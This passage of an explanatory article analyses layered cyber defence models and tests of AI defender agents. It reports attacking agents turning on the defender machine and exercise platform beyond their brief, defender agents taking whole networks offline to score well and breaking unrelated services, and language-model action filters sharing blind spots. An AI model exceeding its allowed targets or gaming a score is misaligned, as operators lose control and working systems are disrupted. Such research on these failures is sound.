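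He also offers a rule of thumb. When *p* and *d* are small, an attacker needs about *n*/*p* attempts and stays undetected with a probability of about e^(−*nd*/*p*). Multiplying by the number of attackers gives the approximate risk, and taking logarithms gives Lohn's condition for a viable defence:

*nd*/*p* − ln(*N*_A) > 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows very slowly, from 11.5 for 100,000 to 13.8 for a million. In the example, the left side is 15 − 11.5, or 3.5. A value of exactly 1 would still leave a breach risk of around 30 per cent, and Lohn says the left side should exceed 1 by more than a few.

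Attackers gain a huge advantage from remembering what they learn. An attacker who must break all 15 layers in a single run, with a 5 per cent chance at each, would succeed about three times in 10²⁰. Lohn also mentions an extreme learner who fails once at each layer and then knows exactly how to beat it. This attacker needs only 30 attempts. If each of the 15 failures carries a 5 per cent chance of detection, the attacker has a 46 per cent chance of getting through unnoticed.

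### Lucky attackers

Lohn's formula uses the average number of failures, so it treats every attacker as if they failed exactly 19 times at every layer. But about 23 per cent of attackers would break a given layer within five tries, which gives the defence few chances to detect them. Others would need 60 tries, and the defence would catch most of them. The lucky attackers raise the overall chance of success by more than the unlucky ones lower it.

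The correct chance is not hard to work out. Let *q* be the probability that an attacker gets past one layer undetected. On the first try the attacker either succeeds, with probability *p*, or fails without detection, with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*), and is then back where they started. So

*q* = *p* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*q*

and therefore

*q* = *p*/(1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*))

With *p* and *d* both at 5 per cent, *q* is 0.05/0.0975, or about 0.51. Lohn's shortcut gives 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. Over 15 layers, this difference compounds to a factor of 100.

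At each layer, an attacker is about as likely to break in as to get caught. If the chances were exactly equal, an attacker would have a one in 32,768 chance of getting through all 15 layers, and about three out of 100,000 attackers would succeed. With the exact value of *q*, the expected number is 4.5, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99 per cent.

The figures in the last column of the table were recalculated with this method and are not in Lohn's paper. All rows assume 100,000 attackers.

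| Defence | Risk by Lohn's formula | Recalculated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, *p* and *d* both 5 per cent | 4.4 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 22 layers | 1 in 20,000 | 4.1 per cent |
| 30 layers | 1 in 50 million | 0.02 per cent |
| 15 layers, *d* doubled to 10 per cent | 1 in 110 million | 1.2 per cent |
| 15 layers, *p* halved to 2.5 per cent | 1 in 110 million | 0.9 per cent |

Like Lohn's formula, the recalculation counts only failed attempts as chances for detection. If successful attempts can also be detected, the risk with 15 layers is 87 per cent, and the defender needs 21 layers instead of 22 to bring it below 5 per cent.

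Lohn's main finding still holds, that the number of layers a defender needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of attackers. Each tenfold increase in attackers requires about 3.4 more layers. However, his 15 layers keep the risk below 5 per cent against 1,000 attackers, not 100,000. Holding the risk to 5 per cent against a billion attackers would take 36 layers.

In the recalculation, doubling the number of layers reduces the risk by far more than the defender's other options. The attacker then has to get through 30 layers instead of 15, with about a one in two chance at each, whereas doubling the detection rate only lowers the chance at each of the 15 layers to about one in three. This contradicts Lohn's claim that the options are interchangeable, which rests on his finding that doubling the layers, the detection rate or the attempts each layer takes would each cut the risk to about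 one in 100 million.

Better detection may still be easier to get than more layers, because every extra layer can slow down or annoy the network's users. Lohn suggests that defenders could set lower detection thresholds if AI checked the extra false alarms. The layers could then stay fixed, and only the sorting of alarms would need reasoning.

Twenty-two layers is a lot, and Lohn acknowledges that a web service open to the internet may have only a few, such as a firewall for web traffic and a check on what visitors type in. An attacker with a valid password can also bypass several layers at once.

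Five per cent is an optimistic value for *p*, too. eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* gives 2026 averages from Picus, a company that sells simulated attacks. Once a simulated attacker had logged in, organisations prevented only 37 per cent of its actions, and the alert score was 14 per cent. These figures do not correspond exactly to Lohn's terms, but if each layer let 63 per cent of attempts through and every attempt had a 14 per cent chance of detection, it would take more than 60 layers to keep the chance of any of 100,000 attackers getting through to 5 per cent. Hardening an organisation's existing layers is more realistic than building that many.

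CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an op-ed in which Lohn sounded more pessimistic than in his paper, warning that layered defence could break down against adaptive attackers operating at scale. The recalculated risk for 15 layers is closer to that warning than to the paper's optimism.

### Flaws that every layer shares

All of these calculations assume that the layers fail independently. But if one administrator's account manages all of them, someone who steals the account's password can switch off 22 layers as easily as two.

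Let *c* be the chance that an attacker can use such a shared flaw, and let *Q* be the chance of getting through the layers one by one. The attacker's total chance is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*Q*

Adding layers brings *Q* closer to zero but doesn't change *c*. Safety engineers call the failure of several barriers from one shared cause a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, points out that even a rare shared cause can account for most of the risk when the barriers are otherwise reliable. For example, two barriers that each fail one time in 100 should fail together one time in 10,000 if they fail independently. A shared cause that occurs one time in 1,000 raises that to about 11 in 10,000.

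Large numbers of attackers make this much worse. The next table is again for 100,000 attackers, with *p* and *d* at 5 per cent. Each attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of using a shared flaw, a figure invented for illustration.

| Layers | Risk with no shared flaw | Risk with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 22 | 4.1 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 30 | 0.02 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
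| 100 | practically zero | 9.5 per cent |

Adding more layers cannot reduce the risk below 9.5 per cent. To reach 5 per cent, the defender would have to make the shared flaw rarer than about one in two million per attacker.

Sometimes a flaw, if it exists, is there for every attacker. If the software that manages the layers has a 2 per cent chance of containing a flaw that at least one of the 100,000 attackers would find, the risk is at least 2 per cent. That minimum would be the same with a million attackers.

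When Lohn (2019) first set out the blockade and delay models, in *Defense in Depth*, he allowed for layers that fail together by multiplying the chance of failure by a constant factor for every layer after the first. With a factor of 1.5, a defender facing the five attacks in his example would need 19 layers instead of about ten. The risk still falls towards zero as layers are added, as it does in his later paper, which leaves the factor out.

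Measurements of real products suggest that adding layers cuts the share of attacks that get through only down to a floor. The testing company NSS Labs ran 1,711 exploits, programs that take advantage of known software flaws, against nine firewalls. Frei (2013), in *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, reports that the firewalls missed 4.0 per cent of them on average. If the misses had been independent, no exploit should have got past more than three firewalls, but eight got past all nine. Every exploit that got past at least seven firewalls got past all nine, so the eighth and ninth firewalls blocked nothing that the other seven had missed.

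Only about one in 200 of the exploits work (eight of 1,711), but an attacker who finds out which eight can use them every time instead of picking at random.

According to Frei, most vendors had the same gaps because they bought or copied the same information about new threats. Antivirus products had a similar problem. In a test of only 43 exploits, single products missed 45.4 per cent on average and pairs missed 26.0 per cent. Pairs would have missed about 21 per cent if their failures had been independent. The products are long out of date, but a modern defender who buys several that rely on the same threat data could easily have the same problem.

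AI layers can share flaws as well. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. Two language models each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2 per cent, but would have missed 1.1 per cent if their errors had been independent. Replacing one of the models with a set of fixed rules cut the combined figure to 1.3 per cent, although the rules alone did slightly worse than the model they replaced. Some dangerous actions may have been hard for every model to recognise, and Yang could not separate that from a shared weakness. No attacker adapted to the filters during the test, so one that did might get past either pair more often.

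This is a good argument for keeping simple rules even in a defence that includes AI. It also suggests choosing rules that have little in common. A method that gets past a limit on new connections, for example, is unlikely to also defeat a decoy account and a phone call to confirm a large transfer. If every layer uses the same product, one method could defeat them all. Variety does not help much, however, if one account can turn off every layer.

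### Attackers who pool what they learn

Similarity among attackers can help the defender. If 100,000 agents run on the same AI model and try much the same things, a defence that stops one may stop most of them, so they count as far fewer than 100,000 independent attackers. Lohn found in 2019 that this effect outweighed the effect of similarity among the defences.

But agents with one owner can also share their discoveries. Lohn leaves sharing out of his 2026 model because attackers would worry about defenders listening in and repairing the broken layers. That makes sense for rival criminal groups, but a single operator with many agents can give them a common memory.

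TechRadar's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense*, written by an executive at the security company Dream, describes an attack on government organisations in Asia that worked roughly this way. It ran for about four days in twelve waves, with up to eight agents at a time, and took control of 85 employees' accounts. When one route failed, the software searched for techniques that suited the government's systems, recorded the result and tried again. The executive sells defences against such attacks, but also says the techniques were not especially novel. Twelve waves of eight agents make at most 96 attempts, so about a thousand operations of this size would reach Lohn's 100,000 in four days.

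If one operator sends agents against the 15 layers one after another, and each agent starts with everything the previous ones learned, the outcome depends almost entirely on what the defender repairs after catching an agent. The following averages come from the same recalculation, with *p* and *d* at 5 per cent.

If the defender removes each agent but repairs nothing, the operator loses about 14 agents before one gets through. Doubling the layers only doubles that loss, to about 28, so the logarithmic relationship that made Lohn's result so encouraging no longer holds. Losing 28 agents won't deter an operator whose agents cost a few dollars each.

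Repairing the layer where the alarm went off does not help, because the agent had not broken that layer yet. If the defender also repairs the last layer that the agents did break, the operator loses about 91 agents. If the defender repairs every broken layer after every detection, each new agent has to begin again, and the operator loses about 22,400 agents.

Lohn assumes complete repair, in which the defender learns from its records everything the intruder broke, then resets the passwords, corrects the permissions and patches the software. Many defenders do much less and leave even stolen passwords working. Going from no repair to complete repair multiplies the operator's losses by about 1,600 without adding any layers.

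Lohn's model is too pessimistic about repair in one way. A patch shuts out everyone relying on that flaw, including attackers the defender has never noticed, and the model leaves out this benefit. An operator whose agents all depend on the same few discoveries would lose a lot from one good patch.

Repair also has to be quick, because other agents keep breaking layers while the defender works, a race that Lohn described in 2019 as "playing whack-a-mole". Suppose eight agents each break a layer every 30 minutes, and each layer stays broken for six hours, which is how long a stolen login stays active in one of TechRadar's examples. About 96 layers will be broken at any moment, so a defender with fewer than that will soon have none left. The number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of agents. If repairs take six minutes instead, fewer than two layers are broken at a time.

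A script can disable an account in well under six minutes. Writing a script that finds every account, password and hidden program an intruder has touched is much harder, because each intrusion leaves a different trail. A defender can avoid some of that investigation by resetting everything after each serious alarm, but this interrupts everyone who uses the network. Reasoning is therefore more likely to help with complete repair than with the barriers.

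Attackers can learn some things by studying defensive products in private, and repairs cannot undo that learning. Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, warns that language models already help people take these products apart and understand how they work. If such study is enough to defeat seven of a defender's 22 layers, only 15 still count, and the recalculated risk from 100,000 attackers rises back to 99 per cent. Attackers cannot privately study what exists only inside the target's network, such as which accounts are decoys.

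## Defenders that plan, learn and reason

The difficulty of scripting a complete repair reflects a general limit that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A regulator is anything meant to keep a system in an acceptable state, such as a thermostat or a network defence. Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances that each need a different one.

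### Counting the responses a defence needs

Let *D* be the number of possible disturbances, *R* the number of responses, and *O* the number of different outcomes that can follow. Suppose that a given response never leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each response can then bring at most one disturbance to the acceptable outcome, or to any other. All the responses together can bring at most *R* disturbances to the same outcome, so the disturbances must spread over at least *D*/*R* outcomes:

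*O* ≥ *D*/*R*

To reach the acceptable outcome every time, the regulator needs *R* to be at least as large as *D*.

Suppose an intruder on a mail server can do one of four things: steal a password, install a malicious program, open a port in the firewall, or create a hidden account. Each has its own fix. If the defence can only change passwords and delete programs, there will be at least 4/2 = 2 different outcomes, so at least one of the attacks must end badly. In this case two do, because neither fix closes the port or removes the account.

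Disconnecting the server, however, cuts the intruder off in all four cases. This breaks the assumption behind the formula, since one response now has the same outcome for four different disturbances. If a response can have the same outcome for up to *k* disturbances, the limit becomes

*O* ≥ *D*/(*kR*)

With *k* equal to 4, a single response is enough. A quarantine rule can therefore stop attacks its author never imagined, and rewriting the malicious program does not help an attacker get past it, as long as the alarm still goes off.

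Disconnecting the server removes the intruder but also stops the mail. If the owner insists on keeping the mail running, the defence again needs four responses and a way to tell which one to use. As in the break-in at the internet provider, intelligence would improve the defence's precision more than its ability to stop the attack.

How reliable the precise response has to be depends on what is at stake. Let *B* be the cost of the blunt response, which is assumed to work every time, and *P* the cost of the precise one. Let *f* be the chance that the precise response fails against a real attack, and *L* the loss if it does. The precise response is cheaper on average when *P* + *fL* is less than *B*, which means

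*f* < (*B* − *P*)/*L*

Suppose that disconnecting an online shop costs $20,000, cutting only the intruder's connections costs $1,000, and losing the customer database costs $1 million. The narrower response is then worth using only if it fails less than 1.9 per cent of the time. If the shop stood to lose only $50,000, a failure rate of up to 38 per cent would be acceptable. The same defender agent could therefore be good enough for a low-value server but far too unreliable for the database next to it. False alarms strengthen the case for the narrower response, because disconnecting the shop over a harmless login still costs $20,000, while failing to cut off that login does no damage.

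### The parts of a defender agent

A defender that chooses among many responses needs more parts than a rule does. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) sets out a general design for one, with parts for sensing, modelling the world, planning, acting, learning and communicating. A NATO research group with scientists from 11 countries produced the design. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and Panico, 2018) explains that it was meant for equipment such as isolated vehicles and sensors, which human security staff cannot easily reach or defend quickly enough.

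Suppose such an agent runs on the computers of an army vehicle that has lost radio contact. Its sensing part detects an unfamiliar program sending commands to the engine controls. The agent then consults its model of the world. *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019) describes this model as covering the normal and degraded states of the agent, its surroundings and the threats to them, along with a record of past defensive actions and their effects. From the detected activity and the model, the agent infers that an intruder probably controls the navigation computer.

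The planning part compares stopping the program, disconnecting the navigation computer and restarting the engine controls. The model predicts that a restart would halt the vehicle. The agent disconnects the navigation computer and checks whether the commands stop. The learning part stores the result for next time. When the radio works again, the agent warns the agents in other vehicles and reports to its human operators.

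*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023) calls such an agent "a doer, not merely a watcher", but much simpler programs can also act. The virus throttle, for example, senses and acts with only a list of five addresses as its model of the world, without needing to plan, learn or communicate.

In an agent built on a language model, the model does most of the interpreting and planning. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes adding a lasting memory, tools for investigating and changing the network, and a human who can step in. It gives an example of a decision that would be hard to reduce to a rule. The agent suspects that a patient intruder has taken over a machine. Isolating the machine at once reduces the danger but may alert the intruder. Letting the intruder continue in a controlled environment may reveal what they are after. The right choice depends on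 what the intruder already has and knows, and on how well the defender can contain them.

*A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) matches types of agent to defensive tasks. Malatji finds that agents that only react suit rapid responses, while agents that plan and learn are better at hunting for hidden intruders but need more computing power and maintenance. The scheme is sensible, but Malatji has not tested it on live networks.

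### Agents trained in simulated networks

The CAGE Challenges, the standard tests for agents trained by reinforcement learning, come from a defence research programme of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In the fourth, from 2024, five agents defend separate parts of a simulated network. Four cover up to 16 machines each, and the fifth covers up to 48. The attacker starts in a contractor's undefended network and can then attack several parts at once.

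At each step, an agent can wait, inspect a machine, delete malicious programs, set up a decoy, block traffic or restore a machine to a known good state. Inspecting takes two steps and restoring takes five, during which the agent can do nothing else. The alarms are sometimes false and miss some real attacks. The team loses points when simulated employees cannot reach the services they need for their work, so an agent that disconnects everything scores badly.

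A typical trained agent has a fixed set of inputs for each machine and a separate output for every action on every machine, so adding a machine to the network means building and training a new agent. Dudman and Bull (2025) remove this restriction in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*. Their agent, TERLA, first turns its part of the network into a graph of connected items and compresses the graph into 70 numbers, however many machines there are. It then chooses one of five general instructions, such as restoring the most compromised machine. A fixed rule selects that machine, ranking those with alerts for both a malicious program and a malicious connection first, then those with only a program alert, then those with only a connection alert.

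Dudman and Bull ran each kind of defender through 100 simulations of 500 steps. A score closer to zero is better.

| Defender | Average score | Loss avoided, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| No action | −6,650 | 0 per cent |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 23 per cent |
| Standard trained agents | −2,825 | 58 per cent |
| Five TERLA agents, trained separately | −2,773 | 58 per cent |
| One TERLA agent, copied to all five parts | −2,048 | 69 per cent |

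The TERLA agents matched the standard agents while acting only 6 to 7 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for the standard agents. The single agent probably did better because it learned from all five parts of the network. Dudman and Bull trained and tested it on the same five parts, so the result shows that one agent can handle both 16 and 48 machines, but not how well it would do on a network it had never seen.

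Their results also show how easily training can go wrong. The TERLA agents learned from a simplified score that counted intruders and broken services but left out whether employees could reach the services. When standard agents trained on the same score, they avoided only 5 per cent of the loss, far less than agents acting at random. The standard agents restored machines and blocked traffic more than the other trained agents did, which disrupted employees' work. The TERLA agents were less able to make this mistake because blocking was not among their five instructions and the fixed rule chose their targets. Some of their success therefore comes from the limits Dudman and Bull placed on what the agents could decide.

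The winners of the challenge also give little reason to prefer learning for its own sake. Dudman and Bull note that the best entries, which used hand-written rules of thumb or kept track of earlier observations and actions, outscored the standard trained agents. The winning designers built their entries specifically to win the contest, so the entries might do badly elsewhere, but so might most trained agents.

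### Twenty-three contests between AI teams

The CAGE attackers are programs inside a simulator. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 contests in which language-model agents attacked and defended real operating systems on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each contest, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes. Each team had one agent to attack the opponent's machine and another to defend its own, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders had full administrative access to their machines, while the attackers started with only the target's address.

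Of the 46 teams, 25 (54.3 per cent) fixed at least one flaw in their own machine and 13 (28.3 per cent) got into the opponent's. If the two rates were really equal, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Nobody knows what share of the flaws the teams fixed, because Hack The Box does not publish a list of the flaws in each machine.

The defenders' lead disappeared when success also required keeping every service running. Only 11 teams (23.9 per cent) managed this, compared with the 28.3 per cent that broke in. When Balassone and colleagues also required that the opponent never get in, the number fell to 7 (15.2 per cent). Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' rate.

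This is weak evidence that attack and defence are equally hard. With so few teams, the figures fit anything from a 14-point advantage for defenders who keep services running to a 22-point advantage for attackers. Some machines stayed secure only because the opposing agent failed to find a flaw.

Twelve contests ended in draws. In ten of the other eleven, the two teams captured equally valuable files, usually none, and the team whose services had stayed up longer won. Balassone and colleagues found that defender agents often changed login settings or services unrelated to the flaw, and that people sometimes had to redirect them. The losing teams' own defenders therefore probably caused much of the downtime that decided those ten contests.

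Fifteen minutes is a short time for a multi-stage attack. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, so newer attackers would probably do better, though newer defenders might also be more careful. The contests still illustrate Ashby's law well, because many agents could find a response that dealt with a flaw, but far fewer could do so without breaking anything.

### Language-model defenders on larger networks

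Until recently, researchers had rarely let a language model defend a whole network. Frydman and colleagues list four earlier systems. Two only gave advice, one of them on a live practice network. A third worked in a simulator. The fourth, AgentNIRS, could apply its own firewall rules, but its developers tested it on recorded data.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put a defending agent and an attacking agent on the same practice network at the same time. The attacker always ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest model in February 2026. The defender ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware.

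The first tests used two networks, one of 6 machines and one of 30, and the attacker had an hour. With no defender, it captured all 6 flags (marked files) on the small network and 20 of 30 on the larger one. A single defender on one machine helped little. On the small network, the attacker used the same flaw on a neighbouring server and still captured 4 of the 6 flags. On the larger network, it captured between 18 and 21, depending on which machine had the defender.

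In two other arrangements, the attacker captured no flags on either network, whichever model was defending. One arrangement gave every machine its own defender, and the other gave a single defender administrative access to all the machines. The single defender cost only $1.31 to $6.41 in model fees for an hour.

The defender agents scored well on the larger network by setting the firewall on every machine to drop all traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. The scoring counted only stolen flags, so the defenders lost no points for taking the whole network offline. The result shows that wide coverage matters a great deal, but it is little evidence about the value of reasoning, because a short script could have done the same.

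The researchers then used two professional training networks and counted the machines that the attacker fully controlled. The defender got a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords. On the first network, which imitates a technology company, the Opus 4.6 defender changed the passwords of all the company's accounts. It also detected 6,192 attempts to guess passwords and blocked the attacker's address. But it left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands the defender used to change the other passwords. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system, read an administrator's new password and used it to take over the company's accounts.

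The defence still helped. The attack took 12 hours and 9 minutes instead of 4 hours and 11 minutes, and the attacker ended up with 6 machines instead of 11. But a checklist would catch the mistake. Without a defender, the attacker had needed no software flaws on this network, only default or reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools. A script that replaced every factory password could have closed several of the routes the attacker used.

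On the second network, which imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency, the Opus 4.6 defender did much better. It used its head start to remove malicious software left by an earlier intruder and to add 17 firewall rules. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and had shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about six more hours disguising its address and trying to tunnel through a remote-access service, but did not gain control of a machine. Unlike a script, the defender found the old malware, worked out which services were exposed and chose what to block accordingly. This is the best evidence so far that a reasoning defender can be precise and effective, though it comes from one run.

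### Small models against large ones

If defenders need models as capable as their attackers', many organisations will be unable to afford them or unwilling to send details of their networks to an outside company. The experiments with alias2-mini suggest that a small model is enough for some defensive work but clearly worse at the rest.

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
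|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, defender on all | 6 of 6 flags lost | None lost | None lost |
| 30 machines, defender on all | 20 of 30 flags lost | None lost | None lost |
| Technology company | 11 machines lost in 4 h 11 min | 6 lost in 12 h 9 min | 11 lost in 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare provider and agency | Full takeover in about 48 h | None lost in 6 h 53 min | None lost in 4 h 39 min |

On the two simpler networks, alias2-mini matched Opus 4.6 in almost every arrangement and finished its first round of hardening in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for Opus. The work was mainly restricting logins and blocking traffic on machines whose passwords the model already had. An organisation that needs only this can use a small model, or perhaps no model.

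The matching result on the healthcare network is less impressive than it looks. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, watched the wrong part of the network, and looked for Windows techniques when the attacker was using Linux tools. The attack failed mainly because of fixed measures the network already had: strong passwords, limits on login attempts and blocks on sensitive files. Readers who saw only the outcome would give the defender too much credit. The run was also short. Without a defender, an early session of about four hours had captured only three machines, and the full takeover took several sessions.

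The small model failed on the technology company's network, where the attacker took over as many machines as it had with no defender. The model detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, and removed malicious software that Opus missed. But it launched 66 parallel agents that mostly worked on the wrong things. They changed none of the company's account passwords and left the monitoring system's default passwords in place. After four hours, one of them switched off password logins on the defender's machine without first setting up another way to log in, which permanently locked the defender out.

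The large model's better judgement made a real difference here. The comparison is somewhat unfair to alias2-mini, because the researchers wrote the defender's instructions for Opus 4.6 and did not adapt them, and smaller models tend to need more explicit directions. On the other hand, most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini. Each result on the professional networks also comes from a single run. An independent group repeating the tests several times could easily get different results.

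People who cite this work tend to leave out these limits. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues that product security in Europe must become continuous and run by agents. As support, he writes that defender agents "out-patch attackers" and that a locally run defender contains an attacker built on a leading model. He doesn't mention the broken services in the first case or the lost network in the second.

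The way designers organise a model's work may matter as much as the model's size. In the COHORT experiments, the team of agents succeeded more than four times as often as the single agent, although both ran on the same small model, GPT-5.4 mini. Frydman and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the improvement to dividing the work into specialised roles and the rest to repeated criticism. Adding agents alone is no substitute for good organisation, as alias2-mini's 66 showed. When COHORT installed its approved network changes one after another, the share of the attack's steps they blocked reached 52 per cent by the fourth change and then stopped rising.

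COHORT's team still failed more than half the time. That is far too often for the online shop's database, but the system can discard changes that fail its tests. A mediocre model is much more useful when something reliable checks its work. Checking takes time, so this approach suits repair and hardening better than responding to an intruder who is already moving.

As an attacker, Alias2-mini captured none of the 164 flags on the eight simpler practice networks, where Opus 4.6 captured 67. As a defender, it could still hold off Opus on two of those networks, which is evidence against the claim that only equally capable defenders can stop capable attackers. A defender has an advantage because it can start with the network's map and passwords, while an attacker has to find a route through an unfamiliar network. That advantage lasts only as long as the defender can stop the attacker by closing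 off routes in advance. Once the attacker is inside and adapting, as on the technology company's network, the defender has to work out what the attacker is doing, and the weaker model falls behind.

### From test networks to real ones

Most doubts about defender agents concern what happens outside the laboratory. In a simulator like CybORG, restoring a machine is a single action that takes five steps. On a real network, restoring a machine may delete a week's orders or break a program that nobody knew depended on that machine. Frydman and colleagues point out that simulators cannot reveal the side effects of real configuration changes.

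COHORT ran its tests on virtual copies of real firewalls, switches and routers, using the manufacturers' own software. This catches commands that a real device would reject and changes that cut off internet access. But the test networks had no Windows computers and used equipment from only a few makers, and the connectivity tests would not detect a broken payroll system.

Trained agents also transfer poorly. TERLA addresses one cause, the fixed number of inputs, but an agent may still have learned habits that work only against the simulator's attackers. Training the attacker and the defender together can help, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite work in which this produced defenders that held up better against sophisticated attackers. Language models avoid much of the problem because they bring general knowledge of computers to each new network. But that knowledge can also mislead a defender,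 as when alias2-mini searched for Windows attacks on a network that was being attacked with Linux tools.

Real attackers may also target the defender itself. When defenders blocked them, some attacking agents in the practice networks went after the defender's machine and the platform running the exercise, until the researchers told them not to. A defender agent with every administrator's password is an attractive target because an attacker who hijacked it would gain all of its access.

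The remaining objection is that people cannot tell why an agent acted as it did. TERLA's five instructions at least make the agent's aim clear. A language model can explain its actions, but that explanation is more text from the same model and may be wrong about the network or about what led to the decision. For many purposes, it is safer to check the action than the explanation. COHORT does this by replaying attacks, which doesn't require anyone to understand how the model came up with the change.

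### How much autonomy defenders get

Researchers give defensive systems much less freedom than offensive ones. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and classified 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems by how much each could do without human approval.

| What the system may do | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend actions only | 0 | 5 |
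| Assist a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| Carry out parts of the work, with approval for critical steps | 5 | 10 |
| Work from start to finish with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

About 83 per cent of the offensive systems were fully autonomous, compared with 14 per cent of the defensive ones. These autonomy levels describe how much authority designers gave each system, not its capability. The same language model could run a fully autonomous attacker and a defender that must ask before every action. The survey covers research systems and excludes those that both attack and defend, so the shares may differ among the products companies use.

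Shahriar and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the consequences of mistakes. Researchers usually run attacking agents in isolated test environments, where a failed attempt wastes a little computing time, but a defender agent is meant for a working network, where a wrong quarantine can stop a business. Criminals have even less reason for restraint, since the damage they cause falls on others.

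Shahriar and colleagues found 50 papers on exploiting flaws and 27 on detecting attacks, but only 6 on responding to them. Hardly anyone has studied response, the stage of defence where precision would be most valuable, and most existing designs wait for a person before acting. Dudman and Bull propose first connecting their agent to a copy of a network with a real detection system, and letting it advise human operators before anyone allows it to act.

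## Finding and repairing flaws before an attack

An organisation that does not trust an agent to act during an attack can still use one beforehand. The agent can spend days looking for flaws in a program, and people can check its repairs before applying them. Once a flaw is repaired, nobody has to detect or contain attacks that rely on it.

Suppose an image viewer has room in memory for a caption of 200 characters, but copies in however many the image file contains. A file with a longer caption makes the viewer overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker may be able to use this to run their own instructions. To repair the flaw, someone has to:

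1. Find it, by reading the code or by fuzzing, which means feeding the viewer huge numbers of malformed files until one crashes it.
2. Confirm it with a file that reliably causes the crash, called a proof of vulnerability.
3. Write a patch, in this case a check that rejects long captions.
4. Test that the file no longer causes a crash and that ordinary images still open.
5. Distribute the new version.
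6. Install it on every machine that runs the viewer.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge to test whether machines could find and patch flaws without human help. The contest ended in August 2016 with a final in which seven systems received the same programs, patched their own copies and attacked their rivals'. The programs were custom-made for the contest, and the systems had no language models (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026).

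Clumsy repairs lowered the score. For each program in each round, the organisers multiplied together scores for availability, security and successful attacks on rivals. Keeping every rival out doubled the result, but a patch that slowed the program or broke some of its functions lowered the availability score, and halving that score cancelled the benefit of full security. Installing a patch also took the program offline for a round, and it scored nothing for that round.

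A system therefore had good reason to leave some flaws unpatched. Suppose, ignoring attacks on rivals, that a working program scores one point in a round when a rival breaks in and two when none does. If rivals would break in every round, a program given a perfect patch scores nothing in the first round and two points in each later one, so it makes up the lost point by the end of the second round. If no rival would ever find the flaw, patching it loses two points.

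### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Seven of 42 teams reached the August 2025 final, where their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of them (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent. The systems in the final took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

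DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts a proof of vulnerability, a patch, a verdict on someone else's report or a bundle of these as a successful task, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. The seven systems repeated each other's work, so a single good system could be much cheaper.

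The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, of which the teams patched 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which 12 were patched. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found another 83 in a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026.

About half of the planted flaws required no reasoning to find. Under ideal conditions, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63, with 30 of the 40 in C programs and 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The finalists found 22 that fuzzing missed. Some of these could be reached only through a correctly structured PDF or spreadsheet, which random changes to a file almost never produce. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this improvement.

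But reliability affected the ranking more than clever methods did. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to the runner-up's 219, mainly because its closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had kept running.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

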